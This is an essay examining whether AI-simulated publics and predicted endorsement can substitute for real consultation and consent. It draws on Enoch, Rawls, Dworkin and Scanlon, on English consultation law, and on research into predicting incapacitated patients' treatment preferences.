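# Simulated publics and predicted endorsement as substitutes for actual human consent

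## What consent does, and what a prediction could replace

A simulated public is a set of AI-generated respondents that stands in for a real population. Someone asks a model the same question thousands of times, has it answer as a different citizen each time, and counts the answers. The result is a predicted endorsement, which is a model's estimate that a person or group would accept a proposal if asked. Philosophers have long argued about a related idea, hypothetical consent, which is agreement that a person did not give but would give under stated conditions. Both ideas raise the question of whether knowing what people would agree to can ever replace their actual consent.

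Suppose a ministry wants to close town centres to private cars on Sundays, and its model predicts that 71% of citizens would accept the rule. The planned consultation would take twelve weeks and a lot of staff time, so an official asks whether the ministry can skip it. If the prediction is right, what would the consultation add?

An official might reasonably ask whether a cheap estimate of public opinion could replace a consultation. The OECD's *Mapping the risks and challenges of using AI for citizen participation* warns that simulation might lead governments to think they no longer need to consult anyone, but real consultations are often poor. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* describes "tick-the-box" exercises that authorities run to satisfy a legal requirement, and citizens worn out by overlapping requests for their views.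 In the OECD's 2023 survey on trust, fewer than one person in three thought their government would adopt an opinion that the public expressed in a consultation.

### Where a figure like 71% comes from

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word (strictly, each word fragment) is. Developers run it over an enormous body of writing and repeatedly adjust the numbers inside it until the words that actually came next get higher probabilities. If the text is a survey question with the options yes and no, the model outputs a probability for each option, which is in effect an estimate of how that sort of writing continues.

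A persona prompt is a description that the researcher puts in front of the question. "You are a 58-year-old electrician in a small town and you drive to work" shifts the probabilities of the answers without changing the model, because people who fit that description tend to write different things about cars than a student in the capital does. The ministry's 71% is the share of yes answers across several thousand such descriptions, in the proportions of the census. This technique is called silicon sampling, and New Statesman (2026) describes it as perhaps the most controversial use of AI in modern polling. The people described do not answer the question and need not exist. A digital twin, by contrast, starts from data about one real person. An AI delegate goes further and states opinions or votes on behalf of one identified person.

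Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Developers continue training an already trained model on a smaller dataset they choose, such as past survey answers paired with each respondent's age, region and income, until its outputs fit that data better.

A reward model takes a text and returns a single number, an estimate of how people would rate it. To build one, developers show human raters pairs of texts, record which text of each pair they prefer, and adjust the model so that the preferred text tends to get the higher score. In the usual set-up the predicted chance that a rater prefers text A to text B depends only on the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

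P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. After training, the reward model can score millions of texts that no human will ever read. This is why people use it, but it also means that predicted approval replaces actual approval at this step.

### Evidence and permission

When the ministry asks people about the Sunday rule, it learns what they want, and often why. A prediction can also supply this information, and anyone can test its accuracy. eWeek's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) describes a test that the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, is developing. The testers give a model the demographic details of a real group and some of its earlier answers, have it predict the distribution of the group's answers to a new question, and compare the prediction with the actual distribution. Comparing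 whole distributions matters because a model can get the average right and still miss what the minority thinks. Simulated respondents may do well on one question and badly on the next, but their forecasts could in principle become very good.

Asking people for consent also lets them use what philosophers call a normative power, an ability to change by choice what other people may do. A University of Maryland page on the philosopher Hallie Liberto's book about consent gives the example of agreeing to let someone into your home, which turns what would be trespass into a visit. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, describes the effect as a release from duties. In this example, you release the visitor from a duty to stay out of your home.

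A power of this sort seems to have no effect until somebody uses it. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, compares this to a race, where you don't get the medal because you would have won under other conditions. He raises this as an objection and then partly answers it. He thinks hypothetical consent can serve one interest behind our concern for autonomy, which he calls non-alienation, but not another, sovereignty. He also allows that even if the fact that someone would agree doesn't make an act permissible, it can be evidence that the act is permissible on other grounds. Similarly, a Christian may ask what Jesus would do without thinking that Jesus's doing it makes it right.

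So the official and a critic could agree that the 71% is exactly correct and still disagree about the consultation, because the official thinks it is enough to know what people would say, while the critic thinks permission comes from people actually saying it.

Not all everyday intuitions support the critic. Enoch relays a case from Tom Dougherty in which somebody gently touches a sleeping train passenger to wake them at the last stop. Hardly anyone would complain, seemingly because the passenger would obviously have agreed. But the stakes are tiny, and the prediction may serve only as evidence that the touch is harmless and welcome.

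Dougherty asks whether forming a mental attitude is enough for consent, or whether consent also requires some outward behaviour. If an attitude is enough, some of the 71% may already have consented, and an accurate prediction would reflect consent that exists. I doubt this covers many cases, since most people form no attitude to a Sunday car rule until somebody raises it.

Even then, the permission would come from their attitude, and the forecast would only be a way of finding out about it.

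### Consultation, ratification and legitimacy

However, the ministry's consultation is not a consent procedure, since nobody who responds has a veto, and this helps the official. The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014) shows the purpose of consultation in English law. The borough had consulted on cutting its council tax support, which lowers the local tax bills of poorer households. According to the extracts from the charity Legal Action Group, the council presented the cut as the inevitable result of reduced central funding, when it could have raised the tax, trimmed other services or drawn on its reserves. The court held the consultation unlawful.

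Lord Wilson gave several reasons for consulting fairly: the authority makes better decisions because it receives and tests the relevant information, the people affected are less likely to feel an injustice, and the practice reflects a democratic principle. Lord Reed pointed out that the common law imposes no general duty to consult people before adopting a measure. This particular duty came from statute, and he took its purpose to be public participation in the council's decision. The court also endorsed an older set of requirements, including that the authority consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage and conscientiously consider the responses.

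A forecast could help somewhat in reaching the better decisions Lord Wilson described. But if Haringey had put its misleading question to a simulated public, the results would have been answers to a misleading question even if the model had predicted them perfectly. A real resident could have written back to ask about the reserves. Participation is even harder to get from a model, since people don't take part when a model forecasts what they would have written. The official can reply that people who never had a veto don't lose one, but they do lose a chance to speak to an authority that has to take them seriously.

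Ratification gives people more than that, because the people concerned approve a decision they could have refused, as in a referendum or a union ballot on a pay deal. In a mini-public, a group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, studies and discusses an issue before giving a judgement. Citizens who were not chosen have not ratified that judgement, however sensible it is.

All of these procedures bear on legitimacy, the standing that entitles a decision-maker to decide for others. *Legitimacy*, in the Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy, likewise ties the word to a ruling organisation's standing to exercise authority and power. Standing is distinct from the quality of the decision, since car-free Sundays could be an excellent rule even if the ministry that made it was not entitled to do so.

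People have long disagreed about where the standing comes from, and the value of a prediction depends on the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) sets out the main positions. For John Locke, nobody comes under another's political power without their own consent, so even a real 71% leaves authority over the other 29% to be justified. Joseph Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if people follow the reasons they already have better by obeying it than by relying on their own judgement. Accurate forecasts might help a ministry meet that condition, although what people would accept can differ from what they have reason to do. Max Weber used "legitimacy" descriptively, to mean people's belief in the authority over them, and a model could in principle forecast that belief too.

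### Advice, defaults and binding decisions

The official's proposal sounds different depending on how the ministry plans to use the 71% figure. The ministry might treat it as advice. Officials would then notice that simulated shift workers object, and still hold the consultation, with a better question about early trains.

A model that only gives advice can still have a large influence on decisions. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) discusses models of a specific person's thinking and grades them by authority. A low-authority twin can only make suggestions, a medium-authority twin can carry out bounded tasks such as booking appointments, and a high-authority twin can commit the person to decisions. In one invented example, a mental-health clinic simulates a patient named Diego's reactions before it changes his treatment. The twin has low authority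 because it can't do anything by itself, but it has a large influence because the clinicians act on its output. A ministry's model has similar influence if the ministry always follows its figure, whatever the ministry's procedures call that figure.

A prediction can also serve as a default that people can correct. Suppose the ministry gives each household the parking permit that the model expects it to prefer, and lets any household swap. Each household then has the final say over its own permit. This doesn't work if the Sunday rule takes effect in March unless a tenth of residents object. One objector can't change the rule, and residents who don't object may agree with it or may not have opened the letter. Correction also requires someone to consider the objection on its merits. Bonagiri and colleagues worry that Diego's therapist will read his disagreement as a symptom that the model had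 predicted, and they want people to have a right to know when someone is modelling them and a way to contest the result.

When a prediction is binding, it determines the decision. For example, a statute might provide that a proposed rule passes whenever predicted support exceeds 60%. Citizens could still vote the government out later, but the decision itself would involve no act by them.

Bonagiri and colleagues reject this kind of substitution and say that simulated publics should supplement participation. Some of their reasons concern accuracy, such as the poor representation of marginalised groups, and a better model would weaken them. Another reason would apply however accurate the model became, which is that institutions may prefer a simulation because real participants are slower, more expensive and more likely to resist. The OECD also denies that a simulation can discharge a government's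 duty to involve citizens, though it mostly asserts this duty rather than arguing for it. It does see a possible use in representing future generations in long-term policy. Those people cannot answer yet, so a forecast would not take the place of their own answer.

### What people would say, and under what conditions

A prediction that "71% would accept" is incomplete without the conditions under which they would accept. The simplest version is about what people would say today, given what they now know and believe, and it can be checked by asking a random sample. Some of the people asked will not have heard that the buses would be free on Sundays, and some will not have noticed that their own street lies inside the zone.

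A ministry might prefer to know what people would say after learning about an issue and discussing it. Deliberative Polling, which James Fishkin of Stanford University originated, tries to find this out by experiment. Organisers question a sample of the public, let its members deliberate, and then ask them the same questions again. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes the changes in opinion as representing "the conclusions the public would reach" with more opportunity to learn and engage. This already infers the views of people who did not take part from the views of those who did. A model that forecasts the outcome does so without any participants, and checking its forecast requires holding the discussion.

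The two forecasts can give opposite results. Support for the Sunday rule might be 71% today and fall to 48% once people see the delivery timetable. Or it might rise from 48% to 71%, and the ministry would then be acting against the present wishes of most citizens on the basis of a discussion they never had. Enoch gives a small-scale example. Someone is about to step onto an unstable bridge, there is no time to explain, and you hold him back. He is refusing at that moment, and the case for restraining him is that he would agree if he knew about the bridge. That case is stronger because he can confirm this a few minutes later, when the interpreter arrives.

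Nobody can confirm a prediction about idealised people, who are fully informed and reason without error, because no such person is available to ask. Somebody also has to decide what counts as good reasoning before the model can produce a figure. Enoch's political example is a citizen who never consented to the state's authority but would have done so had he been rational. Enoch suggests that in this case we may already be asking what reasons there are to consent, and no longer whether this citizen would.

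## The hypothetical contract

A citizen who would consent if he were rational is imaginary. The best-known theory that relies on such imaginary people is John Rawls's. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls, an American philosopher, asked what principles people would choose for their society if none of them could tailor the principles to their own advantage. Much of the later argument about hypothetical consent began as debate about that book.

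Rawls calls the imagined meeting the original position. The people in it, whom he calls the parties, must agree on basic principles of justice for a society in which they will all live, and they choose behind a "veil of ignorance". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, the parties don't know their class, race, gender, intelligence, strength or religion, or what they want out of life. They do know general facts about psychology, economics and biology, and that they share certain fundamental interests. They receive a list of the main conceptions of justice from the history of political philosophy and pick the one that best serves those interests.

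Rawls argues that the parties to the hypothetical contract would pick two principles. One guarantees everyone the same basic liberties. The other requires fair equality of opportunity and allows inequalities of wealth and power only if they benefit the worst-off. His reasoning is roughly that someone who might turn out to be anybody has reason to worry about being poor. Some critics reply that only a cautious person would reason like this, and that a gambler would take a chance on a society with a few very rich people.

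The veil matters because what the parties know determines what they agree to. In John Locke's version of the contract, people know everything about themselves, and Locke assumes that women, and men without enough property, would give up their equal political rights to get the benefits of living under a government. The result is a constitutional monarchy in which a small class of wealthy men vote and hold office. Rawls thought this happened because the rich knew they were rich and could bargain for better terms. Thomas Hobbes also started from rational people without a government, but had them authorise an absolute ruler. The three philosophers reached very different answers largely because they made different assumptions about the people making the agreement.

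### Dworkin's objection

In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin supposes that Rawls is right about what the parties would choose, and asks why their choice should matter to anyone else. If you sign an actual contract, your signature is a strong reason why it's fair to hold you to it, even if you miscalculated your own interests. But nobody signed anything in the original position, and Dworkin writes that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

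Dworkin uses a game of poker to show that a hypothetical agreement does not bind anyone. Halfway through a hand, you and the other player find that the deck is one card short. She suggests abandoning the hand, and you refuse because you are about to win. She says you would certainly have agreed to abandon it if somebody had raised the possibility before the game. Dworkin thinks she may well be right, but that you are not bound by an agreement you never made. Her real argument is that abandoning the hand is so obviously fair that only somebody about to win would object, and she could have made that argument without mentioning an agreement. Or perhaps you would have agreed only because she insisted and you badly wanted to play. In that case you were lucky that she didn't raise the possibility before the game, and your hypothetical agreement isn't even a sign of a good argument for abandoning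 the hand.

Dworkin also imagines owning a painting without knowing its value. On Monday he would have sold it for $100. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. A court would be unfair to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday. He thinks that treating the original position as a binding agreement makes the same mistake. The two principles may be a good bet for people who don't know who they are, but some people will find that another principle would have served them better once they do know. Similarly, before a race you might happily sell a ticket on a long shot for twice what you paid, but that doesn't entitle anyone to take it from you at that price when the horse is about to win.

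Dworkin allows an exception. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding can partly justify a transfusion by saying that the man would have consented, even if the man later has a religious conversion and condemns the doctor. The man's will was inclined towards the transfusion when the doctor acted, and Dworkin says that the man lost nothing by not being consulted.

So the timing of the imagined agreement matters a great deal, as does how much the person knows at that moment. If the ministry forecasts what residents would say today about closing the town centre on Sundays, its forecast is somewhat like the doctor's guess about the patient. A forecast of what they would have said before the delivery timetable came out is closer to the painting example. In either case the residents, unlike the patient, can answer for themselves.

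### A contract that only displays reasons

Dworkin counted himself among the readers who find Rawls's original position persuasive. He looked for the deeper principles that make it so and arrived at a right of all people to equal concern and respect. On his reading, the contract is a halfway point in the argument.

Rawls had described it similarly. In a passage that Dworkin quotes, he says that we already accept the conditions of the original position, or that philosophical reflection could persuade us to. Suppose you believe that nobody should have fewer rights because of their race. You can hold yourself to this belief by asking which principles you would choose if you didn't know your own race. Any authority the answer has over you comes from that belief, so you don't need to have agreed to anything.

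The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends Rawls against Dworkin by calling the original position a device for discovery, which creates no duties that people didn't already have. It adds that the justification of the resulting principles doesn't depend on whether people accept them once they see them. An essay in Revista IDEES claims less for the original position, saying that Rawls meant it to illustrate his principles and their appeal, though some readers treat it as an experiment with a surprising result.

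With this defence, Rawls can answer the objection that nobody signed his contract, but he can't claim the special permission that a signature gives.

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) is the clearest case of a contract used only to display reasons. For Scanlon, an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject. Scanlon uses no veil of ignorance. To test a principle, you compare the strongest objection any individual could make to it with the strongest objection any individual could make to the alternatives.

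Scanlon's best-known example is Jones, who is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has fallen on his arm and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour to go. Scanlon thinks we should free him at once, however many people are watching. Jones's complaint about an hour of agony is stronger than any single viewer's complaint about missing fifteen minutes of football, and the viewers can't combine their complaints to outweigh his.

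Scanlon's test depends on what people could *reasonably* reject, so a model's prediction that 90% of viewers would vote to leave Jones where he is until the final whistle would make no difference to it, even if it were correct. A spiteful viewer might reject a good principle, and a timid person in Jones's place might put up with the shocks to avoid making a fuss. Their answers would be evidence about them, but would not settle whether the principle is acceptable.

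### Does the agreement do any work?

If reasons do all the justifying in Scanlon's theory, it's fair to wonder why he mentions agreement at all. Enoch makes this suspicion precise, although he ultimately wants to keep some role for hypothetical consent. One of the two worries he starts with is the medal objection, that a power has no effect until somebody uses it.

The other worry arises when a patient arrives at a hospital unconscious and needs a blood transfusion. If she were conscious, she would agree to it, because she wants to live, is afraid of death, and cares about people and projects that she can only return to if she survives. But these reasons seem good enough for the doctor to go ahead without considering what she would say. Enoch calls the general version the Transitivity Argument. It holds that the reasons a person would have for consenting can themselves support the "normative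 upshot", which is whatever the consent is supposed to bring about, such as permission to give the transfusion.

1. The normative upshot holds in virtue of the hypothetical consent.
2. The person would consent in virtue of certain underlying reasons.
3. The in-virtue-of relation is transitive: if A holds in virtue of B, and B in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
4. Therefore the normative upshot holds in virtue of the underlying reasons.
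5. Therefore hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the normative upshot.

Enoch finds it implausible to deny step 2 by claiming that the hypothetical consent rests on nothing. We ask what the patient would say if she were conscious, rather than drunk or dreaming, because a conscious person can respond to the considerations that matter. So her answer must rest on those considerations.

Step 3 is a bit more open to doubt, since "in virtue of" can refer to causes or to justifications. If the patient would agree only because she obeys anyone in a white coat, her obedience causes her consent but doesn't count in favour of the transfusion, so step 1 no longer leads to step 2. Enoch avoids this problem by focusing on cases where the reasons are good, such as that of the citizen who would consent to the state if he were rational.

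He then combines the two worries, using a distinction that the legal and political philosopher Jeremy Waldron drew for a different purpose. In will-based theories, consent shows that a person's will is engaged in the right way, while in reason-based theories it shows that the person has the right reasons. If the ministry says that its 71% shows the residents' will, the critic will answer that it shows only what they would will if asked. If the ministry says instead that the 71% reflects good reasons, such as cleaner air and safer streets, it can give those reasons directly and leave the figure out.

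In reply, Enoch accepts the argument as far as step 4 but rejects the move to step 5. A fact can depend on other facts and still explain an outcome. Whether a substance dissolves in water depends on its physical structure, but several different structures can make a substance soluble. If a process in a living cell needs only that the substance dissolves, then solubility explains the process better than the particular structure does, because the process would have gone the same way with any of the other structures. Philosophers call such a property multiply realizable.

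Consent might work like solubility, which different substances can have because of different molecular structures. The patient could have agreed out of fear, love of life, a sense of duty to her family, or the wish to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may proceed in all of these cases, and only when she would have agreed, then the permission depends on whether she would have agreed, not on why. We already treat actual consent this way, since you can let someone into your home without explaining why.

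The reply only shows that hypothetical consent could matter. Such consent also depends on the conditions in the question. Asking what a patient would accept "if she were conscious" leaves her reasons open, but asking what a citizen would accept "if he were rational" comes close to choosing his reasons for him.

### The Christian Scientist and the salt

Enoch uses a second unconscious patient to show that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. She is a Christian Scientist whose faith, in his example, forbids blood transfusions. Neither woman has consented, and we can suppose that surviving would be equally good for both. Yet treating one seems morally different from treating the other, and the natural way to describe the difference is that the first would have consented and the second would have refused. Enoch isn't sure that the difference is large enough to make the second transfusion wrong.

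Enoch's next example is an unconscious man with a severe fear of needles, who would also refuse treatment if he were awake. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat him, but that treating the Christian Scientist is much more troubling. A perfect predictor would return the same "no" for both patients, so the predicted answer can't explain the difference. Asking what they would say if they were perfectly rational doesn't help either, because we can suppose that rationality would remove both the faith and the fear. Nor does asking how they would feel afterwards, because we can imagine a Christian Scientist who is happy to wake up alive even though their religion forbade the transfusion.

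Enoch argues that the Christian Scientist's refusal goes deeper than the anxious man's. He draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. The anxious man may wish he weren't afraid of needles and may not want the fear to decide whether he lives. The Christian Scientist wants to keep her faith and wants it to guide what she does. Giving her blood is an attack on who she is, in a way that treating the man isn't. Enoch calls this interest in living by your own deep commitments "non-alienation."

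Hypothetical consent may still matter alongside deep commitments. Enoch's example is a weak-willed Christian Scientist, who believes as firmly as anyone but would beg for the transfusion if he woke up and realised that he was dying. He would predictably say yes, even though his deepest commitment implies no. Enoch admits that he doesn't find the right verdict clear. He suggests that the man's case differs both from that of the strict believer and from that of the ordinary patient, so the answer and the commitment each count for something. This is a problem for anyone building a predictor of consent, because forecasting what people will say is a different task from identifying what they most deeply believe.

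Enoch gives an example from his own dinner table in which less is at stake. His daughter worries about his health and sometimes refuses to pass him the salt. He appreciates the concern, explains that he understands the risks, and asks again. If she still refuses, she violates his autonomy, even though he has no deep commitment to salty food and his life story will go on much as before. She ignores the fact that the salt on his dinner is his to decide about. Enoch calls the interest in making such decisions oneself sovereignty.

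The daughter might correctly predict that her father would turn down the salt if he had read the latest letter from his doctor. But he has made a decision that was his to make, and the one he would have made under other conditions doesn't replace it.

Enoch decides whether hypothetical consent can replace actual consent by asking why actual consent matters in the situation, and whether hypothetical consent would serve the same purpose. He uses the same test for other imagined substitutes. Hypothetical water can't replace real water for someone who is thirsty, because it doesn't quench thirst. Hypothetical consent can sometimes replace actual consent when the purpose is to protect a person's deep commitments, but not when it is to give the person the last say. His strongest example is consent to sex. If a woman has said no, it is impermissible to go ahead, however one finishes the sentence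 "but she would have agreed if".

He allows some room for interpretation. If a composer has apparently made a slip in her score, correcting it may respect her sovereignty, because it carries out what she decided to write. But if she is in the room and insists that the note is right, changing it does not respect her sovereignty.

### Consent and political authority

Enoch thinks both interests matter in politics, especially sovereignty. He imagines a dictatorship that governs in line with the deep commitments of everyone in the country but gives none of them a say. He grants that the fit with their commitments counts in its favour, but it is still a dictatorship. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020), he makes a similar point about single policies, which can match what you believe and still infringe your sovereignty if the state enforces them without your actual consent. He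 concludes in the 2017 article that hypothetical-consent accounts of legitimate political authority are "hopeless".

He also raises the practical concern that, even if deep commitments matter morally, we may not want the state to diagnose them. A ministry with a detailed model of every household would be doing so.

A critic could object that the argument from sovereignty also counts against real votes. Suppose the town holds a referendum on the Sunday rule and 71% vote for it. The rule still overrides the other 29%, who have not consented. Nobody can have the final say on a rule for a whole town the way Enoch has the final say on his salt. The dictatorship example suggests a reply. People in a dictatorship have no say at all, while a referendum gives each resident an equal share of the decision. That share is much smaller than sovereignty over your own dinner, but residents lose it if a forecast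 replaces the vote.

Enoch's 2017 article leaves open how the two interests relate. Sovereignty may matter in its own right, or only because people who have the last say usually end up living by their own commitments. If the second view is right, a very accurate predictor would weaken the case for asking people, since it could produce the same result without asking them. *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics* (Enoch 2022) applies both ideas to political philosophy and assumes that a life is better, other things equal, for being shaped by the person's own values and choices. If choices count as well as values, a government that matched everybody's values perfectly would still leave out their choices.

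Other philosophers give hypothetical consent a larger role in politics than Enoch does. Cynthia Stark defends it as a form of justification. As Enoch reports her argument, she accepts that your hypothetical consent doesn't directly change how others may treat you. But it can change your reasons for action, and in politics how others may treat you sometimes depends on those reasons. For example, if you would have agreed to a tax under fair conditions, that may show you have reason to pay your share, which may bear on whether the state can make you pay it. Enoch says only that he is unconvinced. The step from your reasons to what others may do does look like the difficult one, since I may have an excellent reason to give money to flood victims without my neighbour being entitled to collect it.

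In *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*, Estlund (2011) defends a more unusual theory, which he calls normative consent. Consent given at gunpoint is void, and he asks why a refusal should never be void in the same way. Suppose a plane has crashed and a flight attendant, trying to help the injured, tells an unhurt passenger to do as she says. It would be wrong for him to refuse, so on this theory his refusal has no effect, and he is under her authority just as if he had agreed.

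The theory has to explain why a wrongful refusal can still be binding in other situations. If your dog has settled in a neighbour's yard and the neighbour refuses to let you in just to annoy you, the refusal is wrong, but you may still have to stay out as long as nobody is in danger. A refusal of sex is binding however petty the motive. He suggests that people have a stronger interest in being free from intrusion than in being free from obligations, but concedes that this idea needs more work.

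The theory would also apply well beyond the state. Manson considers it in connection with organ donation and points out that accepting it means rejecting the assumption that doctors may not use a dead person's organs without consent. That is a radical departure even from opt-out systems.

Enoch thinks that normative consent is especially exposed to the Transitivity Argument. The imagined person consents because morality requires it, so we might as well appeal directly to whatever makes it a requirement. Opponents of the argument reply that a reason can rest on further reasons and still be a reason. Step 1 of the argument is that the authority holds in virtue of the hypothetical consent, and finding a deeper basis for that consent doesn't make Step 1 false. This reply seems right, and Enoch's own reply about solubility depends on a similar idea, but it leaves open how much the consent adds.

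An official can't use the 71% to establish normative consent, which depends on whether residents would be wrong to refuse, not on how many would refuse. Estlund denies that even everyone's actual acceptance is enough to make a policy legitimate. People change their minds, and he sees no good reason to hold a middle-aged citizen to a justification she accepted in college. He therefore requires a justification open to no possible reasonable objection, including objections nobody has yet.

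### Borrowing a colleague's book

The philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil gives an example, which Enoch relays in a footnote, of a correct prediction that doesn't license acting on it. You want to borrow a book from a colleague who is away. He would gladly say yes if you asked, but he would resent your taking the book without asking.

The prediction that your colleague would say yes if you asked to borrow his book is true, and after years of working together you could be certain of it. But it is a prediction about his reply to a request you haven't made. Although he wouldn't mind your having the book, he would object if you took it without asking, because he wants to be the one who lends it.

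Likewise, 71% of residents might accept the Sunday rule if the ministry asked them, while far fewer would accept it if the ministry imposed it after asking a model. An official could and should ask the model about the second case too. A colleague who wouldn't mind whether you asked before taking something from his shelves has less to complain about if you don't ask. But he still hasn't given you permission, unlike a colleague who once told you to take whatever you like.

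For this case, Enoch suggests asking what an ideal adviser would recommend that we do to the colleague, given the person he is, rather than predicting what the colleague himself would say. Such an adviser would know about the resentment and tell us to leave the book alone. This gives the right result, but we can't consult an ideal adviser to check our answer, as we could check a prediction about the colleague by asking him.

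A later paper by Enoch, *How nudging upsets autonomy*, suggests what might be missing even when nobody is resentful. Nudges steer people by arranging their options, for instance by putting fruit at eye level in a canteen. According to the paper, a nudge need not violate either non-alienation or sovereignty, but it breaks the link between them, because having the say is no longer why you live by your own commitments. A similar worry applies to a ministry that sends each household the parking permit it would have chosen and lets anyone swap. The household could have changed its permit, but the permit suits it because the ministry predicted its choice correctly, rather than because the household chose it.

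### Real people and idealised ones

Rawls's parties are ignorant and self-interested because he specified them that way. His argument depends on whether that specification is fair and whether such people would really choose his principles. A survey wouldn't refute him. If a thousand respondents tried to imagine themselves behind the veil and chose other principles, he could say that they had reasoned badly or had not managed to forget who they were. The ministry can't give that reply if its model predicts 71% endorsement and a good sample of residents shows 48%, because it made a forecast about those residents and the forecast was wrong.

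A forecast of real people's answers also reflects what they know about their own circumstances, which the veil of ignorance was meant to exclude. Suppose the Sunday rule sends all the diverted traffic through one poor district. Most residents live elsewhere, and 71% of the town may well accept the rule for that reason. A good model will predict this. Rawls's parties wouldn't know which district they lived in, so they would have reason to look for another route. An accurate forecast of the town's support can therefore be a poor guide to whether the rule is fair.

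Real answers can also reflect injustice in the lives of the people who give them. Enoch discusses adaptive preferences, which people form to fit the options they have. He argues that preferences shaped by injustice are less autonomous, and that oppressed people's consent to their own oppression can't always excuse it. If the residents of the poor district have learned to expect nothing from the council, they may say yes to the traffic too. A model trained on their past answers will predict that yes, and improving its accuracy will only make it reproduce their resignation more closely.

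A developer can try to correct for this by asking the model what residents would say if they knew more, or if they didn't know where they lived. Each correction makes the question less about the actual residents and more about hypothetical people like Rawls's parties. Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, makes large corrections of this kind. After corrections that large, surveying a sample of the town can't test the figure. Predicting what the unconscious patient would say requires much less invention, because she has her own history and beliefs, and we only have to imagine her awake.

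## Predicting what an unconscious patient would choose

Hospitals already predict what real patients would choose. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman, S, whose heart stopped. Lack of oxygen severely injured her brain, and six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions. Her husband and her parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue, but someone has to decide, because continuing it is also a decision.

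If S could speak and understood her situation, her own decision would be final, even if she refused treatment and her doctors thought that foolish. If she can't decide, an advance directive has the most authority. This is a document in which people record the treatments they would want or refuse if they lost the capacity to decide. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, credit two American court cases, *Quinlan* and *Cruzan*, with helping to secure the right to refuse life-sustaining treatment in advance. But many people never write a directive, and no directive covers every illness. When no directive applies, the decision passes to a surrogate, who is either someone the patient named or, in most US states, a relative picked from a standard list. If nobody can work out what the patient would have wanted,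 the usual last resort is the best interests standard, which *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* defines as choosing the option that best promotes the patient's overall well-being.

The standard of substituted judgement requires a surrogate to make the decision the patient would have made, even if he would prefer a different one or a different one would be better for her. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a counterfactual question (what would the patient have decided in these circumstances, if she had the capacity?) and a normative claim that the right decision is the one matching the answer. So medicine already lets hypothetical consent guide decisions about life and death. But S's husband would be both predicting her choice and making the decision, and a computer could take over the prediction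 while leaving the decision to him.

### How often relatives get it right

Researchers cannot ask an unconscious patient whether her husband has guessed her wishes correctly, so they question both people beforehand. The patient says what she would want in an imagined scenario, and the surrogate separately predicts her answer. A 2006 systematic review by Shalowitz and colleagues covered 16 studies of this kind, with 151 scenarios, 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers. More than nine in ten scenarios concerned a treatment needed to save or sustain life. In one, the patient has spent months in a coma after a stroke, and the question is whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stops. Overall, surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly about 68% of the time.

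*Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* gives more detail from the same review. The 95% confidence interval for surrogates' overall accuracy ran from 63% to 72%. Surrogates were right 79% of the time in scenarios about the patient's current health, but only 58% of the time in scenarios about dementia. Earp and colleagues describe surrogates as only slightly better than chance. Since a coin toss would get half of the yes-or-no questions right, that description fits the dementia scenarios but understates their overall accuracy.

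Neither letting patients choose their own surrogate nor having the two discuss treatment in advance improved accuracy in the 2006 review. Later evidence is more mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reviews studies that used scenarios of cognitive impairment and reports a median agreement of 71%, ranging from 33% to 100%. In one of those studies, from 1994, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate.

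The percentages can also flatter the surrogates. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, researchers asked 200 pairs about imagined strokes. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates predicted 96% of the answers correctly. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who said "yes" every time would have beaten the relatives. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each side says yes:

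κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the other scenarios, kappa was as low as −0.02, even though raw agreement across all four scenarios was 76.5%.

Some surrogates may not be trying to predict what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* mentions a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, a review of research on end-of-life preferences found that about 30% of patients change theirs unpredictably, which limits how well any predictor can do with old information.

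### People like the patient

Shalowitz and colleagues asked whether a simple rule could predict a patient's choice as well as a relative could. They based the rule on surveys of the American public, including one in which 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule predicts that a patient would want life-saving treatment only if there is at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate. When a scenario gave no numbers, they predicted that the patient would want treatment if the wording was hopeful and would not if it was gloomy.

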